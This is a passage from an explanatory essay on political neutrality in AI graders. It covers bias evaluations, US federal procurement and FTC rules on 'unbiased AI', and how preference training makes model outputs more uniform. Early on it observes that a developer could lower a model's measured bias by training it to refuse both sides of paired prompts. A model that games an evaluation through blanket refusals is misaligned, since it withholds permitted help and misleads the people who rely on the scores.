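This is good evidence that an AI judge can compare two answers fairly. It is weaker evidence that the same judge could score a single political essay fairly, because comparing answers only requires judging whether they differ, while scoring one essay requires some idea of what a neutral essay would look like. On randomly chosen pairs, the judge also agreed with two human annotators less (0.69) than they agreed with each other (0.81).

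Refusals affect the scores. In 22 percent of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as untrue for one country but not the other, which accounts for much of its high score. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest partly because it often refused both versions. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by training it to refuse both versions every time.

### When one side has the facts wrong

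Suppose one statement attributes recent global warming mainly to burning fossil fuels, and a matching statement attributes it mainly to natural cycles. The evidence supports the first, so scoring them equally for the sake of swap invariance would be a mistake. Some of the lean on climate change in Fulay and colleagues' results may therefore reflect accuracy. Whether to tax carbon is a different kind of question, because people can accept the same science and still disagree about who should pay.

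As with the invented figures in the library essay, a developer could score correctness separately and apply neutrality only to the rest:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) − λ · e(x, y)

Here e is the number of claims in the answer that good evidence contradicts, λ is the penalty for each one, and q is a swap-invariant score for everything else. To find e, a program would list the factual claims in an essay and check each one against sources.

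For example, three essays on a carbon tax might each have a q of 1.0, with λ set at 0.2. One supports the tax and predicts that warming will wipe out humanity by 2040, so it scores 0.8. Another opposes the tax and denies that the planet is warming, so it also scores 0.8. The third accepts the science but opposes the tax because it would hurt poor households, and it scores 1.0. The grader penalises errors on both sides without penalising opposition to the tax.

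This works less well when an essay misleads without stating anything false. An essay on immigration can mention only crimes by immigrants, or only businesses that immigrants founded, and get every fact right. To call either essay unbalanced, the grader has to decide which facts matter, and people disagree about that partly because their values differ. Some words also combine a description with a verdict. Whether a counselling session was "abuse" depends on what happened in it and on what one thinks counsellors should be allowed to do.

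When the evidence is unsettled, the developer also has to decide how strong the case against a claim must be before the grader deducts points. If the threshold is low, the grader will penalize some claims that later turn out to be true, and if it is high, the grader will miss more falsehoods. Someone worried about censorship could reasonably choose a higher threshold than someone worried about epidemics.

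Predictions are easier to judge because developers can eventually check them against what happens. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a research proposal, would measure a model's political preferences separately from its truth-seeking and test prompts that ask for forecasts without value judgments. For example, a model might forecast how a higher minimum wage will affect teenage employment without supporting or opposing the increase. This would show whether the model's politics distort its expectations, but not how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for higher pay.

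For the value part, CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes surveying each side of a dispute to find out what percentage thinks an answer represents its view fairly, even if the answer includes other views too. Under this proposal, the best answer is the one with the highest approval from the side that likes it least. If 90 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other approve of answer A, and 70 and 65 percent approve of answer B, B is better because its lower figure is 65 percent and A's is 40.

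This "maximum equal approval" has the advantage over scoring from a centre that nobody has to locate the centre. Its drawback appears when one side is wrong. Parents who believe that the measles vaccine causes autism may accept a summary of their view but reject it if the writer adds that the evidence is against them. A grader that followed their approval too closely would reward leaving that out, so the penalty for errors would have to take priority over approval.

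### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers commonly test for political bias with paired prompts. For example, a tester asks a model for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another against them, and an AI judge compares the two. If one side gets a full argument and the other gets a short paragraph of warnings, the model fails. In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation based on paired prompts. Abboud and colleagues built on the same idea, but argued that existing tests often miss subtle differences in wording and reasoning.

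OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a method that starts from the standard of objectivity in the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI drew topics such as immigration and energy independence from the platforms of the major American parties, and added cultural issues such as parenting. It then wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard and used them to develop a rubric that covers five kinds of bias. One is "user invalidation", language that dismisses a user's political viewpoint in a way that goes beyond factual disagreement.

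That definition assumes the judge can tell where factual disagreement ends, which is the hard part. The test also measures how well OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's idea of objectivity. This is useful for checking whether training worked, but someone who rejects the reference answers has little reason to accept the scores.

The *Washington Post* reached less flattering conclusions about both companies' models, according to SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. On about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments almost every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, and it never gave a right-leaning view alone. Both companies have since released newer models.

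A model could do well on paired prompts, which test whether it helps both sides when asked, and still get results like these. The *Post*'s categories record which side a model takes when it could have presented both. A model that writes an excellent essay for either side on request might still argue for the left when the user hasn't chosen a side.

The 43 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions had factual answers. A one-sided answer is right if the evidence is one-sided, and a "both sides" answer would then be misleading. But the evidence is unlikely to favour the left on nearly every one of 29 contested issues and never clearly favour the right, so at least some of GPT-5.5's answers probably took a side on questions of value.

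### What federal agencies may buy

The US government began to demand neutral AI in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order tells federal agency heads to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids it to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

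The order binds agencies directly and AI companies only through their contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is closer to requiring neutral aims than neutral effects. If a company's reward model picked up a left-wing lean from science questions, as Fulay and colleagues' did, the company wouldn't have encoded that lean on purpose. Writing a rubric that gave points for recognising systemic racism probably would count as intentional encoding, but the company could comply by disclosing it.

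The order is also lopsided, because the only dogma it names comes from the left. The concepts it objects to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism." A test based on those examples would fail the mirror-image check that Justice Kagan applied to Colorado's counselling law.

Russell Vought, the president's budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report biased outputs. The rules exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there. They expire in December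 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performed in tests, guidance for users and a way to send complaints. Agencies can ask for more, especially for models that the public will use. They may request the developer's standing instructions to the model, an account of training that affects its factual accuracy, any changes made to comply with other governments' rules, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The account of training could cover reward models, although the memo doesn't mention them.

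Vought's approach relies mostly on disclosure, and he tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The objection to self-evaluation is serious because the result can depend so much on the test. A company could report excellent scores on paired prompts without ever asking its model the kind of question the *Post* asked.

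### The purchasing agency's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent 2026 writing a standard contract clause on AI. Its June draft prohibited contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and drew more than 75 comments. Many companies that sell AI to the government didn't build the underlying model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a trade coalition argued these companies could not "guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", according to SUN MEDIA.

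The companies got much of what they wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause that the GSA issued in the autumn, effective October 19. The clause drops the ban on ideological judgements and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, it can charge the contractor no more than 25 percent of the affected order for removing the system. The clause applies to AI that the government buys, and generally not to tools that contractors use internally.

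However, the government kept a broad right to test models. It may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

An automated assessment for ideological content is a grader, so it can have any of the faults described above. If the GSA used judges like those in *PoliticsBench* and treated zero as neutral, it would mark a balanced answer as leaning left. A contractor could also meet the accuracy requirement but fail the ideological test. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true answers, and nearly all of them leaned left.

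*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions from critics. The "Hallelujah" came from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, who thought the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could call some content ideological and then refuse to work with a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on vendors, though less easily than under the draft.

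McSherry's worry is plausible. SUN MEDIA reports that Trump called Anthropic a radical left, "woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and at one point ordered agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. The dispute was about military use, not the content of answers, but it shows how easily a political label can become attached to a contract decision.

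The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, told purchasing leaders across the armed forces that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. He supplied three templates: a form for choosing what information to demand, wording for requests to vendors, and contract wording. Officials can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. The templates are meant to enforce the "Unbiased AI Principles", a phrase the GSA had mostly removed from its clause. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and a civilian agency may therefore have to meet two differently worded standards.

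### From purchasing to consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed applying similar ideas to consumer AI products. Trump had told it to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that a company that distorts a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims may be deceiving consumers, who expect objective and accurate answers.

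PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes an FTC example of a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The FTC also criticises Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. In its view, a company that steers its model's answers to comply with such a law may still be deceiving its customers.

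The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) wouldn't ban models with a political outlook. A company might avoid deception if it was truthful about its model's aims and made clear that it put them ahead of what consumers had asked for or would expect. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. In an actual case, the commission would still have to show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. But companies may change their models just to avoid an investigation.

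Some commenters were more sympathetic to a role for the FTC. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for medical, legal and financial help.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but argue that accuracy makes no sense as a measure of a model's behaviour as a whole. After its initial training, a language model often can't hold a useful conversation until developers train it further, and that training requires choices about which answers to prefer. Those choices therefore don't corrupt a model that was truthful to begin with, and there is no "unaltered" model for the FTC to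 protect.

They also argue that the proposal discriminates by viewpoint, since "historical injustices" and "equity" belong to one side of a political debate. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer about their ideology. A later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The three groups concede that the 2025 order may be lawful for models the government buys, because the government can generally choose what speech to endorse.

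The missing-baseline argument is strong against any attempt to measure how far a model has strayed from the truth as a whole. The experiments on Llama and Gemma support it, because the same preference data produced graders with different values. The argument is weaker in narrower cases. If a company advertised its chatbot as nonpartisan while its reward model secretly added points for praising one party, the FTC could show that the advertisement was false by producing the rubric, without deciding what a neutral chatbot would have said.

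## How one standard of quality makes outputs more alike

A politically neutral reward model could still make a language model's answers more alike. Scoring answers accurately by what most people like can be enough to cause this loss of variety, which researchers call *homogenization*. It can happen within one model, which keeps giving the same answer, or across several models, whose answers resemble each other's.

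### From a 60 percent majority to 98 percent

Suppose annotators compare poems in two styles, and 60 percent prefer the plain style, A, to the ornate style, B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If the reference model writes both styles equally often, the exact solution to the training objective gives the odds after training:

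π(A) / π(B) = exp((r(A) − r(B))/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With the penalty weight β at 1, the odds of a plain poem are 1.5 to 1, so the trained model writes plain poems 60 percent of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred them. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes plain poems 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of annotators preferred ornate ones.

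Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Here p is the share of people who prefer answer y. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80 percent majority becomes 99.9999 percent. At β = 0.01, a 51 percent majority would become about 98 percent.

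The same can happen to opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and job training, 15 percent a universal basic income and 10 percent tax cuts for the wealthy. If annotators' choices between pairs of answers followed those proportions, a model trained with β set to 0.1 would recommend the minimum wage about 25,000 times for every time it recommended education.

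Slocum and colleagues accept that amplifying the majority's preferences can help when the minority made mistakes. Annotators disagreed 37 percent of the time in the dataset the study used, and researchers think much of that was random error. But if the 40 percent really do prefer ornate poems, the model now rarely writes the kind they like.

Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but the tendency is still visible. Slocum and colleagues print two stories about a doctor and a close family member, both written by a model trained with direct preference optimization. In both, a Dr. Amelia looks after her father.

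### A preference for familiar text

Majority amplification needs a majority that prefers one style. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a mechanism that can work even when two answers are equally good. They argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, because people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to take in. They call this *typicality bias*, and add it to the reward as a separate term:

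r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y|x)

r_true is how good the answer really is. The second term is higher for answers that the reference model was already likely to write, which serves as a rough measure of familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Training then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so training shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

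*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful, and the paper puts α at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that predictability goes with higher ratings, but equally correct answers can still differ in how clear or well organised they are. If predictable answers are also clearer, part of α is a preference for quality. The ratings were also for helpfulness, and readers may want more surprise from a poem.

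Suppose the reference model produces one coffee joke twice as often as another, and the two are equally funny. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the trained model produces the more common joke about 104 times as often as the other. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both jokes are 20 tokens long, the corrected exponent is only about 1.3, and the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.4.

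The gap in log-probability between two stories can be much larger than between two jokes. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the stories in one set of pairs differed by an average of 0.4 per token. With the same α and β, a gap of that size would multiply the odds in favour of the more predictable story by about ten.

Training made the same paper's small models write more predictable stories but barely changed how they judged stories. Their estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, though the experiment used only ten prompts and can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. A model that has learned to write predictably may still, as a judge, reward predictable writing in the next model, but that feedback loop did not make these models' stories more predictable.

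*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also favour the recognisable styles of model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose answers are common in reward models' training data.

### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known measurements of homogenization come from Jiang and colleagues' study of open-ended requests. They had more than 70 language models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each. They then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, where values near 1 mean the answers are close in meaning and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

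Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both were versions of Qwen. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

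In September 2026, a group at Stanford challenged this evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a blurb for an invented religion. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways, by having an AI model label the ideas and by grouping the answers mathematically:

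| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouping) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | – | 61% |

The last figure is from the original study, under a setting meant to increase variety. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea, but the models' answers still passed that level two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the effect remains, but that nobody knows how much of it is abnormal because nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests are. They tried to collect such answers from paid workers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

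Three methods of counting clusters in the original study's data gave 4, 5 and more than 40, rather than two. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had an AI model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them and a weaver in 13.6 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2 percent included a river and only 3.3 percent included weaving.

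This result is in one respect worse than two clusters, since nine in ten answers compared time to a river. But time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have made that comparison since antiquity. If 85 percent of human writers would make it too, the models are only repeating a human cliché.

Jiang and colleagues' current text is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The caption to the time-metaphor figure now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the body still mentions two primary visual clusters. The paper now states that unrelated pairs are "not a matched baseline". It also treats changes to both training and how a model picks its words as part of the solution.

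Changing the prompt can easily restore some of the missing variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea for a topic fell from 48 to about 35 percent. They did not find a significant rise in the number of different ideas, and did not check whether the metaphors were good. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers, such as five coffee jokes, with a probability for each, and reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. So the trained models can still produce less common answers, but a user who makes a plain request will rarely see them.

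### Where in training the variety goes

Measurements of finished models can't show whether a grader caused the sameness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines separate stages of training, which is possible because the developers of Olmo 3 publish copies of the model from each stage. The Think version learned to reason before answering, and the Instruct version learned to answer directly. Both first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained on tasks with checkable solutions. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to training on rewards.

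The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much their meanings differed. These are the changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Final rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before the developers trained on any preferences. Think's examples came from just two other models, which may explain why it lost so much at that stage. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think, but its examples came from more sources, and it regained some of the variety. A single standard of quality is therefore only part of the explanation, at least for Olmo. But the models that supplied the examples had also been trained, so some of the sameness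 may have come from other developers' graders.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because on tasks with right answers, outputs also vary less when a model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that correct answers becoming more alike accounts for 83 percent of the lost variety on one instruction-following test, but only 38 percent on a programming test.

With stories, there is no such way to separate the two. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt varied about as much as 6.9 completely different ones would, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The base model is easy to beat because it hasn't learned to follow requests, but a user who wants one story is still clearly better off with the trained models. Someone reading a thousand stories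 might prefer the base model's because they vary more.

The trained models also used more varied words even as their stories became more alike. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have thought variety was improving.

### Models can also be too varied

A model is too uniform only in comparison with something. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people by asking how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If π(a) is the share of answers that are a, the chance of a match is

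C = Σ π(a)²

They divide the model's C, the chance that two of its outputs match, by the human C. A ratio above 1 means the model's outputs vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more. If people split 60 to 40 between plain and ornate poems and the model splits 98 to 2, C is 0.52 for people and 0.96 for the model, so the ratio is about 1.85.

On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested were too uniform, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, ratios based on how similar the programs were ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model varied more than human programmers. Further training on people's answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. This is good evidence that training doesn't have to reduce variety. But the models were imitating a sample of human answers that already contained the right mix,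 and a grader that gives each answer a score doesn't provide a mix to imitate.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

Defenders of a uniform default often say that users who want something else can ask for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether that remains true as training goes on. They trained models to always choose the same side in everyday dilemmas where two cultural values lead to different reasonable choices, such as putting oneself or the group first.

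The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family that the training had left out. At first, they could still take the other side when instructed to. With more training, or a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of which value the instructions described.

When the researchers asked the models which of two answers expressed the opposing value, the models often chose the wrong one on the same questions, so their failures were mostly not refusals. Training them only to recognise the two values restored much of the lost ability and left their default mostly unchanged.

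Dierking and colleagues made the training deliberately one-sided, so a commercial model trained on many kinds of request would probably lose less of the ability. The ability also lasted longer when models wrote freely than when they picked from two options. Still, a strong default may give worse results to people who override it. If taste works like cultural values, which nobody has shown, a model trained always to prefer plain poems might eventually write ornate ones badly when asked for them.

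### Better stories that resemble each other

Patterns in models' writing matter more if they spread to people's own writing. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from AI. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found the same year that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content. Anderson and colleagues, also in 2024, found that ChatGPT users came up with more ideas, in more detail, than users of another creativity tool, but that different users' ideas were less distinct.

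The comparison with unaided writers avoids part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, because it shows how varied the stories would have been without AI. It also shows why it is hard to rely on writers to solve the problem. Each writer gets a better story by using the AI, but readers see more stories of the same kind. A grader that scores one story at a time measures the improvement in each story and misses the loss of variety.

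These experiments used models several generations old and don't show that graders caused the similarity. A writer who got an idea from a friend would probably also write something closer to that friend's other ideas. The effect of AI could be larger because millions of people consult the same few models, but a short experiment can't measure that.

### Does neutral grading prevent the drift?

A developer could try to reduce sameness by having graders stop judging taste. Whether this works depends on what the graders reward instead.

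If a grader scores taste on one scale and more people prefer plain poems, the optimum under a small β is a model that writes almost nothing else. The Olmo results fit this, since learning from preference pairs reduced variety in both versions. But those pairs mixed taste with correctness and helpfulness, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from taste. Commercial models may lose variety at the same stages, but this is an inference, since their training is mostly secret.

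A grader that gives no points for taste is better at preserving variety, because a constant score leaves the reference model's mix of outputs unchanged. RL-Zero is the closest practical test of this. Its rewards did not cover creative writing, and its stories were about as varied as the base model's. They were no better, though, winning only about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories. RL-Zero also skipped imitation training, so we can't attribute the result to its rewards alone. If a model has already learned sameness from a narrow set of examples, a grader that gives no points for taste would preserve it.

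Few developers would use a grader that gave every poem the same score, garbled ones included. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can favour the more common of two equally good outputs whenever there are worse ones to avoid. In their analysis, the ratio between the shares of outputs i and j changes during training as

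d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an output's current share and a is its *advantage*, its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model writes sonnets 50 percent of the time, free verse 30 percent and garbled text 20 percent, and the grader gives 1 to any competent poem and 0 to garbled text. The average reward is 0.8, so both kinds of poem have an advantage of 0.2. The push towards sonnets is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and the push towards free verse is only 0.06. By the time the garbled share has fallen to 2 percent, sonnets outnumber free verse by about three to one, up from five to three, though the grader never preferred them.

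Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse unavoidable, which seems too strong. The push weakens as the garbled text disappears, and their own equation gives no drift if every output scores the same. A KL penalty also counteracts the collapse. Under the exact solution with that penalty, two kinds of poem with equal scores keep their original ratio of five to three. In a simple experiment, standard training did settle on one of several equally rewarded regions of a grid. Sinha and colleagues also tested reasoning puzzles and molecules, but not poems or essays.

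Typicality bias can also let taste into a grader that is supposed to ignore it. If developers train a craft-only grader on people's votes, and people find familiar writing better made, the grader will learn to reward familiarity as if it were craft. This is an inference from the helpfulness ratings, because *Verbalized Sampling* includes no separate ratings of craft.

Finally, a developer might try to be neutral by rewarding a balanced, hedged voice. Suppose a third of the reference model's essays about closing the town library argue for closing it, a third argue against, and a third present both sides. The grader scores the two one-sided kinds equally and gives the balanced essays 0.3 more. With β at 0.1, each balanced essay becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to the others, so balanced essays grow from 33 to 91 percent of the output. The grader satisfies swap invariance, since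 neither side of the dispute gains on the other, but nearly everyone who asks now gets the same kind of essay.

The formula shows that such a reward would have this effect if training reached its optimum. No experiment seems to have tested this on real essays, and graders don't necessarily reward hedging unless developers tell them to. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models tend to prefer long, cold and confident answers, which would produce a different uniform voice. A model trained to be balanced might also get worse at arguing one side, as Dierking and colleagues' models did with the values they were trained against, but this is only a guess.

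A balanced essay on the dispute over the library at least contains both arguments, so someone who wants to understand the dispute may learn more from it than from a forceful essay for whichever side the model happened to pick. A poem halfway between plain and ornate has no similar benefit. It may please neither the readers who like plain poems nor those who like ornate ones, and a grader that rewarded it would be imposing a third taste on both.

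## Graders that represent disagreement

A developer can build a grader that keeps track of disagreement instead of rewarding a compromise or ignoring taste. Suppose again that, of 100 readers, 60 prefer a plain poem and 40 prefer an ornate one. Ordinary training on a single score, with the penalty weight β at 0.1, produces a model that writes plain poems 98 percent of the time.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

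A *distributional* reward model predicts how much people's ratings of an answer would vary. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built one with the technique that image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. A language model converts the request and the answer into a list of numbers. A smaller network uses those numbers to refine random noise, step by step, into a rating. Starting from different noise can give a different rating, so repeating the process 32 times gives an estimate of the spread.

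They compared these estimates with a dataset in which several people had rated each answer from 0 to 4. About a quarter of the answers had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same spread for every answer. For correctness, the model beat this baseline on the same measure but did slightly worse than it on two others.

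The model predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63 percent of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it also did so for 38 percent of the answers on which people nearly agreed, so a predicted split is only weak evidence of real disagreement.

Knowing the spread doesn't help the 40 readers unless the developer uses it. By default, Wang and colleagues average the ratings, which gives a single score again. They also tested a more cautious score:

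score = μ − 0.4 · σ

Here μ is the average rating and σ is the standard deviation. If every reader gives their preferred poem a 4 and the other a 0, the plain poem averages 2.4 and the ornate one 1.6. Both have a σ of about 1.96, so their cautious scores are about 1.6 and 0.8. A forgettable poem that all 100 readers rate 2 has a σ of 0, so its cautious score is 2, higher than either. On the benchmarks, ranking answers by cautious score led to better choices, but the gains were less than 0.4 percentage points. The cautious score penalises art that divides its audience, so it would have marked down Manet's early paintings.

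A grader can also use the spread to decide when to abstain, much as Liu and colleagues used disagreement between two judges. When Wang and colleagues' model skipped the 30 percent of comparisons it was least sure about, its accuracy on one set of helpfulness judgements rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. If it gave the plain poem a 60 percent chance of outscoring the ornate one, its uncertainty would be 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would probably skip the pair. It would also skip a pair that readers agreed about if it couldn't predict their verdict.

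Predicting the spread is harder when the data contains only choices between two answers, because the same choices fit different spreads. If ratings follow bell curves, a 60–40 split could equally come from averages 0.25 apart, where the difference between ratings has a standard deviation of 1, or from averages 2.5 apart, where it has a standard deviation of 10. For models that predict both an average and a spread, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fixes the scale by adding coarse labels of each answer's quality.

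In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues instead trained an AI judge to predict how people's verdicts would split. For the two poems, the ideal output is "60 percent". That reports the disagreement accurately, but a developer still has to decide what a model should learn from it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a way to learn a small set of reward functions that split between outputs in the same proportions as people do, without first sorting the people into groups. For the poems, three of five functions could score the plain one higher, and two the ornate one. The developer trains a separate language model on each function and sends each request to one of the five models at random. If each model writes only the style its function scores higher, 60 percent of the poems will be plain.

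A single reward function that always ranks the plain poem first is off by 40 percentage points on this pair, a squared error of 0.16, while the set of five has no error. In the paper's experiments, such sets had a lower average squared error than the best possible single function. The drawback is having to train and run several language models.

### Choosing the jury

A distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose whose judgements count. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate something new, much as a film recommendation system predicts what each customer will like. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws 100 juries that fit, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

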